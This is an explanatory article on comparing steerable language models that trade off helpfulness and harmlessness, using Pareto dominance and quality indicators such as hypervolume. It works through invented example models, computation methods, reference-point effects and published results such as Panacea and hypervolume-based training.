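# Comparing steerable language models with Pareto front quality indicators

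## Steerable language models and the sets of scores they produce

A steerable language model takes two inputs: a prompt, and a statement of how much the user values each of several qualities in the answer. Helpfulness and harmlessness are the usual pair. Developers train the model so that its answers change as the statement changes, which lets one system serve people who want different trade-offs. (Elsewhere in AI research "steering" often means editing a network's internal activations while it runs. The word has no such meaning in this literature.)

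A steerable language model can give a different average result at each setting tested, so one score per model is not enough to compare two of them. Researchers therefore compare whole sets of results, using measures called quality indicators. They borrowed these from evolutionary multi-objective optimization, a branch of computer science whose algorithms return many trade-offs at once.

### From weights to scores

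An objective is one quality on which testers score answers, such as helpfulness, and a higher score is always better. The scores usually come from reward models, one per objective. A reward model is trained to take a prompt and an answer and output a number. Objectives often conflict, so that no single answer scores best on all of them. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) uses the prompt "How can I make a bomb?" as an example. A full answer would presumably score well on helpfulness and very badly on harmlessness, and a flat refusal would do the opposite.

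The user states the wanted trade-off as a weight vector: non-negative numbers, one per objective, that sum to 1. With two objectives a single number is enough, since a weight of 0.25 on helpfulness leaves 0.75 for harmlessness. The weights also fix what the model ought to maximize. If an answer scores $r_1$ on helpfulness and $r_2$ on harmlessness, its value to a user with weights $(w_1, w_2)$ is

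$$w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2,$$

and the sum simply gets longer with more objectives.

Developers have several ways to make a model follow the weights. The most direct is to train a separate copy for each weight vector by reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, so eleven weight vectors require eleven training runs and eleven stored models. Rewarded Soup, a method from 2023, needs only one run per objective. It trains one model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then averages their parameters in the proportions the user asked for. Multi-Objective Decoding uses the same kind of specialized models but keeps them separate, and at each step it mixes their probabilities for the next token according to the weights. Other developers train a single model with the weights as part of its input. Lee and colleagues put the weights in a sentence at the start of the prompt ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful")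 and, as training goes on, shift their sampling toward the weight vectors on which the current model performs worst. They report that this took 8.95 GPU hours, about a tenth of the time needed for one run per weight vector.

Merging and decoding-time mixing use a combination rule to produce the intermediate settings, without training the model at them. Good results at the two extremes are therefore weak evidence about the settings in between, and a tester has to try several weight vectors. At each one, the tester runs the model on a batch of prompts, scores every answer with every reward model, and averages the scores for each objective. These averages form the model's score vector at that weight vector. The model's solution set is the set of its score vectors at all the tested weight vectors.

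### Dominance, and three invented models

The table holds the solution sets of three models. All the numbers are invented. Each entry gives helpfulness first and harmlessness second.

| Weight on helpfulness | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 9) | (6, 8) | (7.5, 7.5) |
| 0.25 | (4, 8) | (6.5, 7.5) | (7.5, 7.5) |
| 0.5 | (6, 6) | (7, 7) | (7.5, 7.5) |
| 0.75 | (8, 4) | (7.5, 6.5) | (7.5, 7.5) |
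| 1 | (9, 1) | (8, 6) | (7.5, 7.5) |

Model A's scores change greatly with the preference weights. Model B's scores change only within a narrow range. Model C gives the same balanced result whatever the weights are.

One score vector dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Model B's (6, 8) dominates Model A's (4, 8), because harmlessness is equal and helpfulness is higher. Neither (1, 9) nor (9, 1) dominates the other. Dominance is useful because it doesn't depend on a user's exact weights. The dominating vector has a higher weighted sum for anyone who puts positive weight on both objectives.

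The Pareto front is the set of attainable score vectors that no other attainable score vector dominates, so moving from one point on the front to gain on one objective means losing on another. For a language model the front is unknown, and a tested model gives only an approximation of it. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, point out that the space of possible policies is infinite, which makes a search for the whole front intractable. They also note that training on a weighted sum cannot select points where the front bends inward. Such training also gives no credit for helpfulness when its weight is exactly 0, so the model may end up less helpful than it could have been with the same scores on the other objectives.

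Dominance extends from single vectors to sets. One solution set dominates another if every vector in the second is dominated or equalled by a vector in the first, and the reverse does not hold. This relation comes from *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* (Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues, 2003), which calls it "better" and reserves "dominates" for a stricter case without ties. *Quality Assessment of Pareto Set Approximations* (Zitzler, Knowles and Thiele, 2008) lists four possible relations between two sets: the first is better, the second is better, they match each other, or they are incomparable.

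Models A and B are incomparable. B's set does not dominate A's because no vector in B's column reaches 9 on harmlessness to match A's (1, 9), and none matches A's (9, 1) either. A's set does not dominate B's because A has no vector with at least 7 on both objectives, which it would need to cover B's (7, 7). Model C is incomparable with both. Neither A nor B has a vector that covers C's (7.5, 7.5), but C does not dominate A or B because none of its vectors reaches 8 on either objective.

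Dominance cannot narrow the choice between the three models any further, so an evaluator who ranks them has to decide, openly or not, how much weight to give users with different priorities. Someone who cares only about harmlessness gets 9 from Model A, 8 from Model B and 7.5 from Model C. Someone who weights the two objectives equally gets 6, 7 and 7.5, which reverses the order.

### Why evolutionary optimization needed indicators

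The same difficulty arose decades earlier in engineering. Zitzler and colleagues give the example of computer system designers, who want to see the available trade-offs before they choose a design. Exact methods often require too much computation for this, so engineers use evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions and improve it by variation and selection. Emmerich and Deutz (2018) describe such a population as search agents that collectively approximate the Pareto front. One run returns a set of solutions, usually with no guarantee that any is optimal.

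Two optimizers with a single objective can be compared by which one finds the better value. With several objectives, each optimizer returns a set of points, some of which may dominate points in the other set while the rest are incomparable. For a long time researchers plotted both sets and compared them by eye. Plots work well enough for two objectives, but they don't measure how far apart the sets are, and they become hard to read beyond three objectives. *On the Performance Assessment and Comparison of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimizers* (Fonseca and Fleming, 1996) made an early quantitative proposal, defining an optimizer's typical performance by analogy with the median so that statistical tests can be applied. Two years later Zitzler and Thiele introduced the hypervolume, which is the size of the region a set dominates, and coverage, which is the share of one set's points that another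 set dominates or equals. The survey *Quality evaluation of solution sets in multiobjective optimisation* categorises 100 indicators.

Most of them aim at one or more of four properties, which *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) calls convergence, spread, uniformity and cardinality. In plainer words:

- closeness to the true Pareto front;
- extent, or how much of the front the set covers;
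- evenness of the gaps between points;
- the number of points.

The invented models rank differently on these qualities. Model A has the greatest extent, with scores from 1 to 9 on each objective, compared with 6 to 8 for Model B. Model B's points are evenly spaced, unlike Model A's. Nobody can measure closeness absolutely without the true front, but in the middle of the range Model C's (7.5, 7.5) dominates B's (7, 7), which dominates A's (6, 6). Models A and B each supply five distinct points, and Model C supplies one.

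How much each property matters depends on preference. Evenness alone means little, and *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) warns that evenly spaced solutions crowded into a tiny area typically do not serve the person who has to choose. A set that covers the entire front evenly does not always have the best indicator value either. In *An Analysis of Quality Indicators Using Approximated Optimal Distributions*, Tanabe and Ishibuchi (2020) searched for the arrangement of points that scores best on each of nine indicators, for eight shapes of three-objective front. In many cases the best arrangement was not the even one, and it depended on both the indicator and the front, so choosing an indicator also means choosing what a good set looks like.

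These tools also assume that the user chooses from a finished set, which does not carry over cleanly to language models. In the setting that Tanabe and Ishibuchi describe, the decision maker sees the whole set and then selects a solution from it, so it makes no difference how each point came about. A user of a steerable model instead supplies weights and gets whatever the model produces at those weights. An indicator that takes only the set as input discards the link between weights and results, which is why de las Heras Molins and colleagues object that an agent can ignore the user's preference and still do well on the mainstream measures. The table includes Model C for that reason.

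### Pareto-compliance, and the limit on one number per set

An indicator should at least respect dominance. An indicator is Pareto-compliant if it never ranks a solution set above one that dominates it. Zitzler, Knowles and Thiele call this property monotonicity. Their strict version requires that a set that dominates another always get a strictly better value.

Many natural measures fail even the weaker test. Suppose a fourth invented model scores (9, 9) at every weight. Its set dominates those of Models A, B and C, and every user would do at least as well with it. But it scores only 1 on a count of distinct points, against 5 for Model A, and zero on a measure of extent. Among indicators that take one set at a time, the hypervolume passes the strict test, and in 2020 Tanabe and Ishibuchi still described it as the only known Pareto-compliant indicator.

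A one-set (unary) indicator assigns a number to each solution set separately, so we can rank models by their numbers. A two-set (binary) indicator assigns a number to an ordered pair of sets. Hypervolume is normally a one-set indicator, and coverage is a two-set indicator. One-set indicators are far more popular, partly because their values stay valid when someone adds a new model to the comparison. However, a handful of them, such as one for closeness and one for diversity, cannot settle every comparison.

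They cannot, and the 2003 paper contains a proof. Let $I_1, \dots, I_k$ be any finite list of one-set indicators, and write $I(S)$ for the list of values they give to a solution set $S$. Let $E$ be any rule that takes the two lists $I(S)$ and $I(T)$ and answers yes or no. Zitzler and colleagues show that with two or more real-valued objectives there is no choice of indicators and rule for which

$$E(I(S), I(T)) = \text{yes} \iff S \text{ dominates } T$$

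holds for all solution sets $S$ and $T$. Each half of the equivalence is easy to get separately. A rule that always answers no never makes a false claim of dominance, and a rule that always answers yes never misses a true one. What no finite list can deliver is both halves at once.

The argument is by contradiction. Suppose the sets of the invented Models A and B have identical values on all $k$ indicators. Model A's set dominates the set that contains only (1, 9), since it includes that vector and four others. Model B's set does not, because it never reaches 9 on harmlessness. The rule has the same inputs in both cases, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. A perfect rule therefore needs at least one indicator to differ between any two different sets. (Sets with a single vector need a small variation of the argument.) On a continuous line of score vectors along which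 helpfulness rises as harmlessness falls, no point dominates another, so every subset of the line is a valid solution set. But a line has more subsets than there are lists of $k$ real numbers, however large $k$ is, so two different subsets must share all their indicator values, which contradicts the requirement.

This proof requires sets of unlimited size, which a tester who tries five weights never produces. For sets with a fixed maximum number of vectors, Zitzler and colleagues construct a single one-set indicator that is enough to decide whether one set dominates another. The indicator packs the decimal digits of all the scores into one long number, and the comparison rule recovers both sets from their numbers and checks dominance directly. The indicator is useless as a measurement because the difference between two such numbers has no meaning.

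A second theorem in the same paper matters more for small sets. It covers the usual rule, under which one set counts as at least as good as another when it does at least as well on every indicator. Even if each model yields only one score vector, this rule needs at least as many indicators as objectives to give a correct verdict. With two objectives, a pair of indicators can be enough (the two raw scores are such a pair), but no fixed pair is enough once a tester adds humour to helpfulness and harmlessness. *A Novel Pareto-optimal Ranking Method for Comparing Multi-objective Optimization Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues, 2024) cites this result in favour of using many indicators. It ranks algorithms on ten indicators by treating each as an objective, so its ranking must again deal with incomparable algorithms.

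One-set indicators support only a weaker inference. If Model A's set has a larger hypervolume than Model B's, then B's set does not dominate A's, but hypervolume alone does not show whether A's set dominates B's or the two are incomparable. Diversity measures do not support even this inference, because a set can score higher on several of them and still be dominated. For example, Model A's set has a greater extent and more points than the invented (9, 9), which dominates it.

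Two-set indicators do not have this limitation in principle. An indicator could simply return 1 when the first set dominates the second and 0 otherwise, and coverage can also detect dominance when it is computed in both directions. However, comparing every pair of models in both directions takes six numbers for three models and ninety for ten, and these numbers may not produce a consistent ranking.

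A good two-set indicator correctly shows that neither Model A nor Model B dominates the other, as the table already did. Any further claim about which is better, or by how much, depends on assumptions about preferences. Zitzler, Knowles and Thiele therefore ask anyone who claims that "optimizer 1 outperforms optimizer 2" on the basis of hypervolume to add that hypervolume reflects the decision maker's preferences. The same qualification applies to claims that one steerable model has a better Pareto front than another.

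## Computing the hypervolume of a set of scores

Hypervolume is the size of the region that a solution set dominates, and larger is better. On a plot with helpfulness along the bottom and harmlessness up the side, each score vector dominates everything below it and to its left. That region is unbounded because scores can always get worse, so the evaluator chooses a poor score vector, called the reference point, and counts only the dominated area above and to the right of it.

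The idea extends to any number of objectives. For a solution set $S$ with $m$ objectives and a reference point $r$, Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen (2018), in *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point*, use the standard definition

$$\mathrm{HV}(S, r) = \mathrm{vol}\Big(\bigcup_{s \in S} [r_1, s_1] \times \dots \times [r_m, s_m]\Big).$$

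Each product of intervals is a box with one corner at the reference point and the opposite corner at a score vector $s$. With two objectives, the boxes are rectangles and the volume is an area. The boxes usually overlap, but the formula takes their union, so shared regions count once.

### Adding up the strips

With two objectives the calculation needs only pencil and paper. First discard any vector that another vector in the set dominates, then sort the rest by helpfulness and cut the region into vertical strips, one ending at each vector. A strip is as tall as the harmlessness score of the vector at its right-hand edge. With the reference point at (0,0), the invented Model A gives five strips:

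| Helpfulness range | Width | Height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 to 4 | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 to 6 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 to 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 to 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 54 |

Model B's hypervolume is the total area of one wide strip and four narrow ones, which is 48 + 3.75 + 3.5 + 3.25 + 3 = 61.5. Model C's five identical vectors cover a single 7.5 by 7.5 square, so its hypervolume is 56.25.

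So B ranks first, C second and A last. C ranks above A even though C's outputs don't depend on the weights and A's depend on them the most. The regions covered by A and C share 48 units of area. A covers 6 units that C misses, in two thin slabs where one of the scores is above 7.5, while C covers 8.25 units that A misses, near the middle. A user who strongly prioritizes one score wants outputs in those slabs, but hypervolume counts a unit of area the same wherever it lies.

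The hypervolume contribution of a vector is the area lost when that vector is removed from the set. For Model A the contributions are 1, 6, 4, 6 and 1. The two extreme settings give the model its range but add only one unit each to its total of 54. For Model B the contributions are 3, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 3. With only its two end settings, B would still score 60, so its three intermediate settings together add 1.5. Smooth steering between the ends can therefore add little to a model's hypervolume.

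Dominated vectors add nothing to the hypervolume because their boxes lie wholly inside other boxes (Yang and Ding, 2007, *Novel algorithm to calculate hypervolume indicator of Pareto approximation set*). This matters more for a steerable model than for an optimizer. Suppose Model A scored (2,2) at equal weights instead of (6,6). A user who asked for balance would get a poor answer, but the hypervolume would fall only from 54 to 50. It would also be 50 if the model scored (0,0) there.

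Friedrich and colleagues note that a given dominated volume does not show how well a set approximates the front. A hypervolume of 54 is informative only when compared with other hypervolumes computed from the same reference point and the same scores.

### Why a dominating set has the larger hypervolume

Hypervolume is Pareto-compliant because, if a set $S$ dominates a set $T$, every vector in $T$ is dominated or equalled by some vector in $S$, so each of $T$'s boxes fits inside one of $S$'s boxes. The region under $S$ then contains the region under $T$ and is at least as large.

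For the strict version, the reverse relation fails, so $S$ contains a vector $s$ that no vector in $T$ dominates or equals. Every vector in $T$ is therefore lower than $s$ on at least one objective. Because $T$ is finite, the smallest of these gaps is positive, so a small box just under $s$ lies outside the region $T$ covers. That box has positive volume, so $S$ has the larger hypervolume.

The last step requires $s$ to be strictly better than the reference point on every objective. Otherwise its box has no width in some direction and no volume. With a reference point of (1,1), Model A's vectors (1,9) and (9,1) would add no volume, and the total would be 37. The three middle vectors alone also give 37, although A's full set dominates them. Yang and Ding require only that the reference point be no better than any vector in the set. Under that looser condition, a dominated set never has a larger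 hypervolume than the set that dominates it, but the two can tie. Lee and colleagues avoid ties by setting the reference point on each objective a tenth of the range below the lowest score of any compared method.

Pareto compliance does not constrain how an indicator ranks incomparable sets, and the sets of the three invented models are all incomparable with each other. Their hypervolumes of 61.5, 56.25 and 54 therefore rank them only by the area each set dominates, measured from the reference point (0,0).

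### Cost with more objectives

Strips work for two objectives because the region has a simple staircase edge. With more objectives the boxes intersect in more complicated ways. Friedrich and colleagues list the fastest exact methods known when they wrote, for $n$ score vectors and $d$ objectives:

| Objectives | Growth of running time |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | $n \log n$ |
| 4 to 6 | $n^{(d-1)/2} \log n$ |
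| 7 or more | $n^{(d+2)/3}$ |

The exponent grows with $d$, and this is probably unavoidable. Friedrich and colleagues cite a proof that no exact algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of objectives unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

For a language model, the number of vectors grows too, because covering more objectives takes more weight vectors. Varying the weights in steps of 0.25 gives 5 weight vectors for two objectives and 715 for ten. The bound for ten objectives is $n^4$, which is about 260 billion for 715 vectors, ignoring constant factors. Evaluators look for alternatives because of this growth.

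The choice of algorithm also matters. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) uses the textbook inclusion-exclusion formula, which adds the volumes of all the boxes, subtracts the overlaps of every pair, adds back the overlaps of every three, and so on. For the two end settings of Model B, this gives 48 + 48 − 36 = 60, as before. The formula has 31 terms for five vectors, but for 715 vectors the number of terms has more than two hundred digits.

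When exact methods are impractical, evaluators estimate the hypervolume by sampling. They draw random points in a box that starts at the reference point and contains all the score vectors, and check for each point whether some vector in the set is at least as good on every objective. They then multiply the share of points that pass by the volume of the box. In a 10 by 10 square, about 54% of random points would pass for Model A. With 10,000 points, the standard error is about half a unit of area, which is ample for distinguishing A from B and adequate for distinguishing A from C. Each check takes only one comparison per vector and objective.

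This method can have a large relative error in high dimensions, because the dominated region may be a tiny share of the box. If only 1% of the box is dominated, the same 10,000 points give an error of about 10% of the hypervolume.

Mukherjee and colleagues describe another estimate, from earlier work by Zhang and Golovin. It uses rays sent from the reference point in random directions and the distance each one travels before leaving the dominated region. Along a direction $w$, a ray leaves the box of vector $s$ at the smallest of the ratios $s_j / w_j$ (scores measured from the reference point), and it leaves the whole region at the largest of these exits over all vectors. Raising each distance to the power of the number of objectives and averaging over many rays gives a result proportional to the hypervolume. The computation time no longer explodes with the number of vectors, but the error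 bound grows in proportion to $\sqrt{2^J/N}$ for $J$ objectives and $N$ rays, so each extra objective doubles the number of rays needed for the same guarantee. Mukherjee and colleagues did not use this estimate in their experiments because they had few vectors and could compute the hypervolume exactly.

### Does hypervolume favour the middle of the front?

Researchers disagree about which parts of a front hypervolume favours. A common complaint is that it favours the middle, and Model B's win over Model A looks like an example. Some have reported instead that it favours the boundary, and others that it favours parts that curve one way over parts that curve the other.

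*Theory of the Hypervolume Indicator*, by Auger, Bader and colleagues, studies how to place a fixed number of points on a known two-objective front to maximise hypervolume. According to Friedrich and colleagues' summary of the result, the slope of the front determines which points are best.

The simplest case is a straight front, such as an invented one on which helpfulness and harmlessness always sum to 12. Measured from (0,0), five evenly spaced points from (2,10) to (10,2) have a hypervolume of 60, while five points crowded into the middle, from (5,7) to (7,5), have a hypervolume of 46.5. Evenly spaced points have the highest hypervolume on a straight front, so the complaint is false there.

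On a curved front, the points that maximize hypervolume are unevenly spaced. Between two neighbouring points, the staircase edge of the dominated region misses a roughly triangular piece under the front. If the points are $h$ apart in helpfulness and the front falls by $g$ units of harmlessness per unit of helpfulness, the triangle's area is about $g h^2 / 2$. Adding a point to a region recovers roughly the area of one such triangle. The best placement therefore makes all the triangles equal in area, since otherwise moving a point from a region of small triangles to a region of large ones would increase the hypervolume. This makes $h$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{g}$ and the density of points per unit of helpfulness proportional to $\sqrt{g}$, so the points are denser in helpfulness where the front is steeper.

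On a plot, a reader sees the density of points along the curve, which is proportional to $\sqrt{g/(1+g^2)}$. This density is highest where $g = 1$ and the front falls at 45 degrees. It is still about 70% of the peak where $g = 4$ or $g = 1/4$.

The complaint is thus true only for some fronts. On a symmetrical curved front, the 45-degree stretch is in the middle, and the best points do crowd there. But if a model loses almost no harmlessness until its helpfulness is nearly at the maximum, the 45-degree stretch is close to the helpful end, and the points crowd there instead. Whether the points look crowded or evenly spread can also depend on the scale of the plot. Multiplying every harmlessness score by ten moves the 45-degree stretch, but it also multiplies every hypervolume by ten (if the reference point is scaled too), so the same points remain the best ones.

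For example, suppose helpfulness times harmlessness equals 16 everywhere on a front. If both ends must be included, the five points with the largest hypervolume are (1,16), (2,8), (4,4), (8,2) and (16,1). On an ordinary plot, the gaps between neighbouring points are smaller in the middle than at the ends, but in ratios the spacing is even, because each step doubles one score and halves the other. Friedrich and colleagues prove that on straight fronts and fronts of this kind, when both ends are included, the set with the largest hypervolume is also the best approximation, in the sense that multiplying its scores by the smallest factor is enough to cover every point of the front. They find by numerical calculation that on some other shapes these two criteria choose different sets.

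Model B wins because it is better in the middle and because its vectors have a large area beneath them when measured from (0,0). The theory doesn't explain this win, because it compares different placements of points on one front, and A and B are on different fronts, since B's (7,7) dominates A's (6,6). The reference point affects how much the ends of the range count, and it determines whether the best placement includes the ends of a front at all.

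### Panacea and a twelvefold gain

Panacea was an early single-model approach to steering, and it shows how hypervolume figures look in a real comparison. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, start from LoRA, a cheap way of fine-tuning that freezes a model's original weight matrices and learns a small correction to each. They write the correction as a sum of a few components, each with a number (a singular value) that sets its strength. For each matrix $W_0$ and user weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$, the adapted matrix is

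$$W = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{8} \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} s\,\lambda_i\, u_{8+i} v_{8+i}^{\top}.$$

The first sum has eight components, which are the same for every user. The second has one component per objective. Each of these components has a strength equal to the user's weight on that objective times a scaling factor $s$, which the model learns separately for each matrix. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.2 to 0.8 makes the helpfulness component four times stronger throughout the network, with no new training. For each training batch, Zhong and colleagues draw a random weight vector, with extra draws at the extremes, and optimise the objectives combined according to those weights.

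The Panacea paper also proves that its method recovers the whole Pareto front. The proof assumes that the adapted model can reach the maximum of the combined objective for every weight vector, and the paper describes its assumptions as easy to satisfy. The result depends mostly on this assumption, which no one can check in practice, so the main evidence for the claim is experimental.

The main comparison is with Rewarded Soup, which averages the parameters of one specialised model per objective. The last two columns below are calculated from the published hypervolumes.

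| Test | Objectives | Rewarded Soup | Panacea | Ratio | Gain per axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless (Llama 1) | 2 | 517.28 | 915.04 | 1.8 | 33% |
| Helpful, harmless (Llama 2) | 2 | 519.38 | 840.45 | 1.6 | 27% |
| Helpful, harmless, concise (Llama 2) | 3 | 13,519 | 17,097 | 1.3 | 8% |
| Chat styles (Llama 3) | 3 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.7 | 20% |
| Chat styles (Llama 3) | 4 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 2.7 | 28% |
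| Chat styles (Llama 3) | 5 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 4.1 | 33% |
| Chat styles (Llama 3) | 10 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 12 | 28% |

The first three rows use reinforcement learning and score answers with reward models. The chat rows cover styles such as humorous, philosophical and concise, and their scores come from the model's loss on sample answers in each style. This measures how well the model predicts such text, but does not directly measure how good its own answers are.

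Zhong and colleagues describe the ten-objective result as an order of magnitude better and say that the advantage widens as objectives are added. The ratio does widen, but volume multiplies across dimensions. If every side of a ten-dimensional box becomes 10% longer, the volume grows by a factor of $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6. To compare results across different numbers of objectives, we can calculate how much longer each side would have to be, if all sides grew equally, to produce the observed ratio. For ten objectives, this is the tenth root of 12, about 1.28, or a 28% gain per axis. That is the same as with four objectives and less than with five. The smaller hypervolume is rounded to 0.01, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 23% to 38%.

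A 28% gain on every axis is still a large improvement, if it holds up, but it is not a tenfold improvement in anything a user would notice. There is also no sign in these figures that the advantage keeps growing. The 28% is a geometric average, so Panacea may have gained much more on some styles than on others. The gain also depends on the reference point, which Zhong and colleagues define as a fixed point that every solution dominates. They don't give its coordinates, so a reader cannot recompute these ratios or tell how they would change with another choice.

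The results are closer when both methods use direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of answers labelled better and worse. Scores in that test are the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly. On Llama 1, Rewarded Soup had a hypervolume of 0.319 and the standard version of Panacea had 0.322. A second version of Panacea, which combines the objectives by a different formula, had 0.317. Zhong and colleagues repeated one experiment with three random seeds but ran the others only once, and a difference of 0.003 from a single run is very weak evidence that one method is better.

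Zhong and colleagues also compared Panacea with eleven separately trained models, one for each tested weight vector on helpfulness and harmlessness. Many researchers treat this compute-intensive approach as an upper bound, but Panacea's front was better. They suggest that learning several trade-offs at once helps with each of them. That is plausible, but the comparison also suggests that the separate models did not set an upper bound, perhaps because a training run can stop short of the best result it could reach.

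### Training on hypervolume

If a larger hypervolume means a better set, a developer can train for it directly. Several groups have tried this, with mixed results.

Mukherjee and colleagues' method, HaM, trains five policies at once that share one network except for the final layer, which produces the next token. For each policy and objective, HaM computes how much probability the policy gives to the training answers, counting answers with high rewards more heavily, and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. It trains the policies to maximize the hypervolume of the five resulting vectors, measured from (0,0). For two policies, this is the sum of the areas of two rectangles minus their overlap, so training can increase it both by enlarging each rectangle and by moving the policies apart. Users choose from the trained policies instead of giving HaM weights.

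Mukherjee and colleagues plotted reward-model scores and counted a win for one method when every point on the other's front was dominated by some point on its own. HaM's front dominated those of both baselines in six of nine plots (three pairs of objectives for each of three model set-ups). One baseline trained separate models on fixed weighted sums, and the other put the desired rewards in the prompt. The models were small, with at most 6.7 billion parameters.

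Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, use hypervolume more lightly. They train one policy at fixed weights by reinforcement learning and, after each step, measure its scores on validation prompts. They then compute $\Delta\mathrm{HV}$, the hypervolume that these scores add to the best ones so far, and multiply all rewards at the next step by

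$$0.5 + 1.5 \tanh(\Delta\mathrm{HV}).$$

The multiplier halves the next rewards after a step that adds nothing to the hypervolume, and nearly doubles them after a step that adds a great deal. Lu and colleagues tested it by training an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, with accuracy, short answers and clear reasoning as objectives. They ran three reinforcement learning algorithms with three sets of weights each. In four of the nine combinations, training with the multiplier beat the same training without it on all three average scores. In the other five, it scored higher on some and lower on others. Accuracy improved in seven of the nine.

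Lu and colleagues describe the savings in training steps as marginal. Their figures show a saving of 2.5 steps out of about 66 with one algorithm and small losses with the other two, so on average there is no saving. With one algorithm, equal weights on the three objectives produced the largest multipliers, and so the strongest hypervolume signal, but the final scores were worse than with unequal weights. They conclude that the signal needs careful calibration.

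The third method trains a small network to write five-token prompts for a frozen language model. *MORL-Prompt* (Jafari, Mekala and colleagues, 2024) samples 128 outputs for a prompt, scores each output on three objectives, and uses the hypervolume of those 128 points, measured from zero, as the reward. Each point is a single output, whereas an evaluator of a steerable model averages over many prompts, so one unusually good output can dominate the reward. In an invented case with two objectives, if 127 outputs score (2,2) and one scores (9,9), the hypervolume is 81, the same as if every output scored (9,9). Jafari and colleagues therefore also tried a simpler reward, the average over outputs of the product of each output's scores, which is about 4.6 in this case.

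Training on the product of the scores, the simpler signal, worked better than training on hypervolume. In rewriting modern English in Shakespearean style, training on the product reached an average product of 36.04, against 32.44 for hypervolume and 30.91 for the plain average of the scores. In translation from German, the figures were 65.98, 63.21 and 65.48, so training on hypervolume did worse than the plain average it was meant to improve on. Jafari and colleagues used small models, GPT-2 and a small version of T5, and averaged the results over three seeds.

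The test also favored the product method. Jafari and colleagues compared the methods at the checkpoint where each had its highest average product, and the product method had been trained on that same measure. Its lead in average product therefore partly reflects its training target. The individual scores give a fairer comparison. In the style task, the product method raised the score for preserving content from 19.56 to 34.58, while the score for style fell from 79.25 to 57.78.

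The same problem arises for hypervolume. *Multi-Objective Generative Optimization via Expected Hypervolume Fine-Tuning* (2026) introduces the newest of these methods, which fine-tunes a generative model to maximise the expected hypervolume of $n$ random samples, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. It reports that training with modest $n$ also improves the hypervolume of larger samples. This is a useful check that the gain does not depend on one sample size, but it still tests the model on the quantity it was trained to maximise.

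Training on an indicator also passes its blind spots on to the model. With (0,0) as the reference point, a training signal based on hypervolume would be higher for Model C than for Model A, and Model B's three intermediate settings would add almost nothing to it. A developer who wants the model to respond to its weights needs another term in the training objective. Lee and colleagues train on weighted sums of rewards and use hypervolume only afterwards, so a high value is at least evidence about something the training did not directly aim at. If only one of two models was trained on hypervolume, its developers should expect it to lead on hypervolume, and the case that it is better has to rest on other measures, such as Mukherjee and colleagues' dominance plots or the separate scores that Lu and colleagues report.

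## Choosing the hypervolume reference point

Hypervolume is the area that a solution set dominates above the reference point, so it depends partly on where the evaluator puts that point. With the reference point at (0,0), the invented Model B ranked first, Model C second and Model A last. Moving the point along the diagonal can put any of the three first, even though all the scores stay the same.

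### Lowering the point

Take a solution set with no negative scores. Call its best helpfulness score $a$ and its best harmlessness score $b$; the two usually come from different settings. When the evaluator moves the reference point from (0,0) to $(-t,-t)$, the dominated region keeps its old area and gains three pieces:

- a strip to the left of the old region, $t$ wide and $b$ tall, because the most harmless vector dominates everything there;
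- a strip below the old region, $a$ wide and $t$ tall, because the most helpful vector dominates everything there;
- a square of side $t$ in the corner.

Adding these up gives

$$\mathrm{HV}(-t,-t) = t^2 + t\,(a+b) + \mathrm{HV}(0,0).$$

Model A's best score on each objective is 9, Model B's is 8 and Model C's is 7.5. With the reference point at $(-t, -t)$, their hypervolumes are $t^2 + 18t + 54$, $t^2 + 16t + 61.5$ and $t^2 + 15t + 56.25$. As $t$ increases, A overtakes C at $t = 0.75$ and B at $t = 3.75$. The formulas also work for a reference point above (0,0), where $t$ is negative, as long as the point is at or below every score in the set.

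| Reference point | Model A | Model B | Model C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−10, −10) | 334 | 321.5 | 306.25 | A |
| (−3.75, −3.75) | 135.56 | 135.56 | 126.56 | A and B tie |
| (0, 0) | 54 | 61.5 | 56.25 | B |
| (1, 1) | 37 | 46.5 | 42.25 | B |
| (5, 5) | 1 | 6.5 | 6.25 | B |
| (6, 6) | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | C |

The only term that both grows with $t$ and differs between models is $t(a+b)$, so with a very low reference point, hypervolume ranks models by the sum of their best scores on the two objectives. An evaluator who sets the point far below the scores to be safe therefore rewards range. For Models A and B, the best scores come from the two end settings, so the three settings in between no longer affect the ranking.

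The size of a lead also depends on the reference point. B's hypervolume is 14% larger than A's at (0,0), 26% larger at (1,1) and 7.5% larger at (−1,−1). Once A is ahead, its lead peaks at 4.3% near $t = 15$, then shrinks because the $t^2$ term shared by both hypervolumes grows faster than the difference between them. A reported 15% lead in hypervolume is therefore hard to interpret without the coordinates of the reference point.

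The reference point's two coordinates can differ. At $(-s,-t)$, with $s$ for helpfulness and $t$ for harmlessness, the hypervolume is $st + sb + ta + \mathrm{HV}(0,0)$, and A's lead over B is $s + t - 7.5$. A therefore has the larger hypervolume at any reference point whose coordinates sum to less than −7.5, such as $(-8,0)$ or $(0,-8)$, as long as neither coordinate exceeds 1, A's lowest score.

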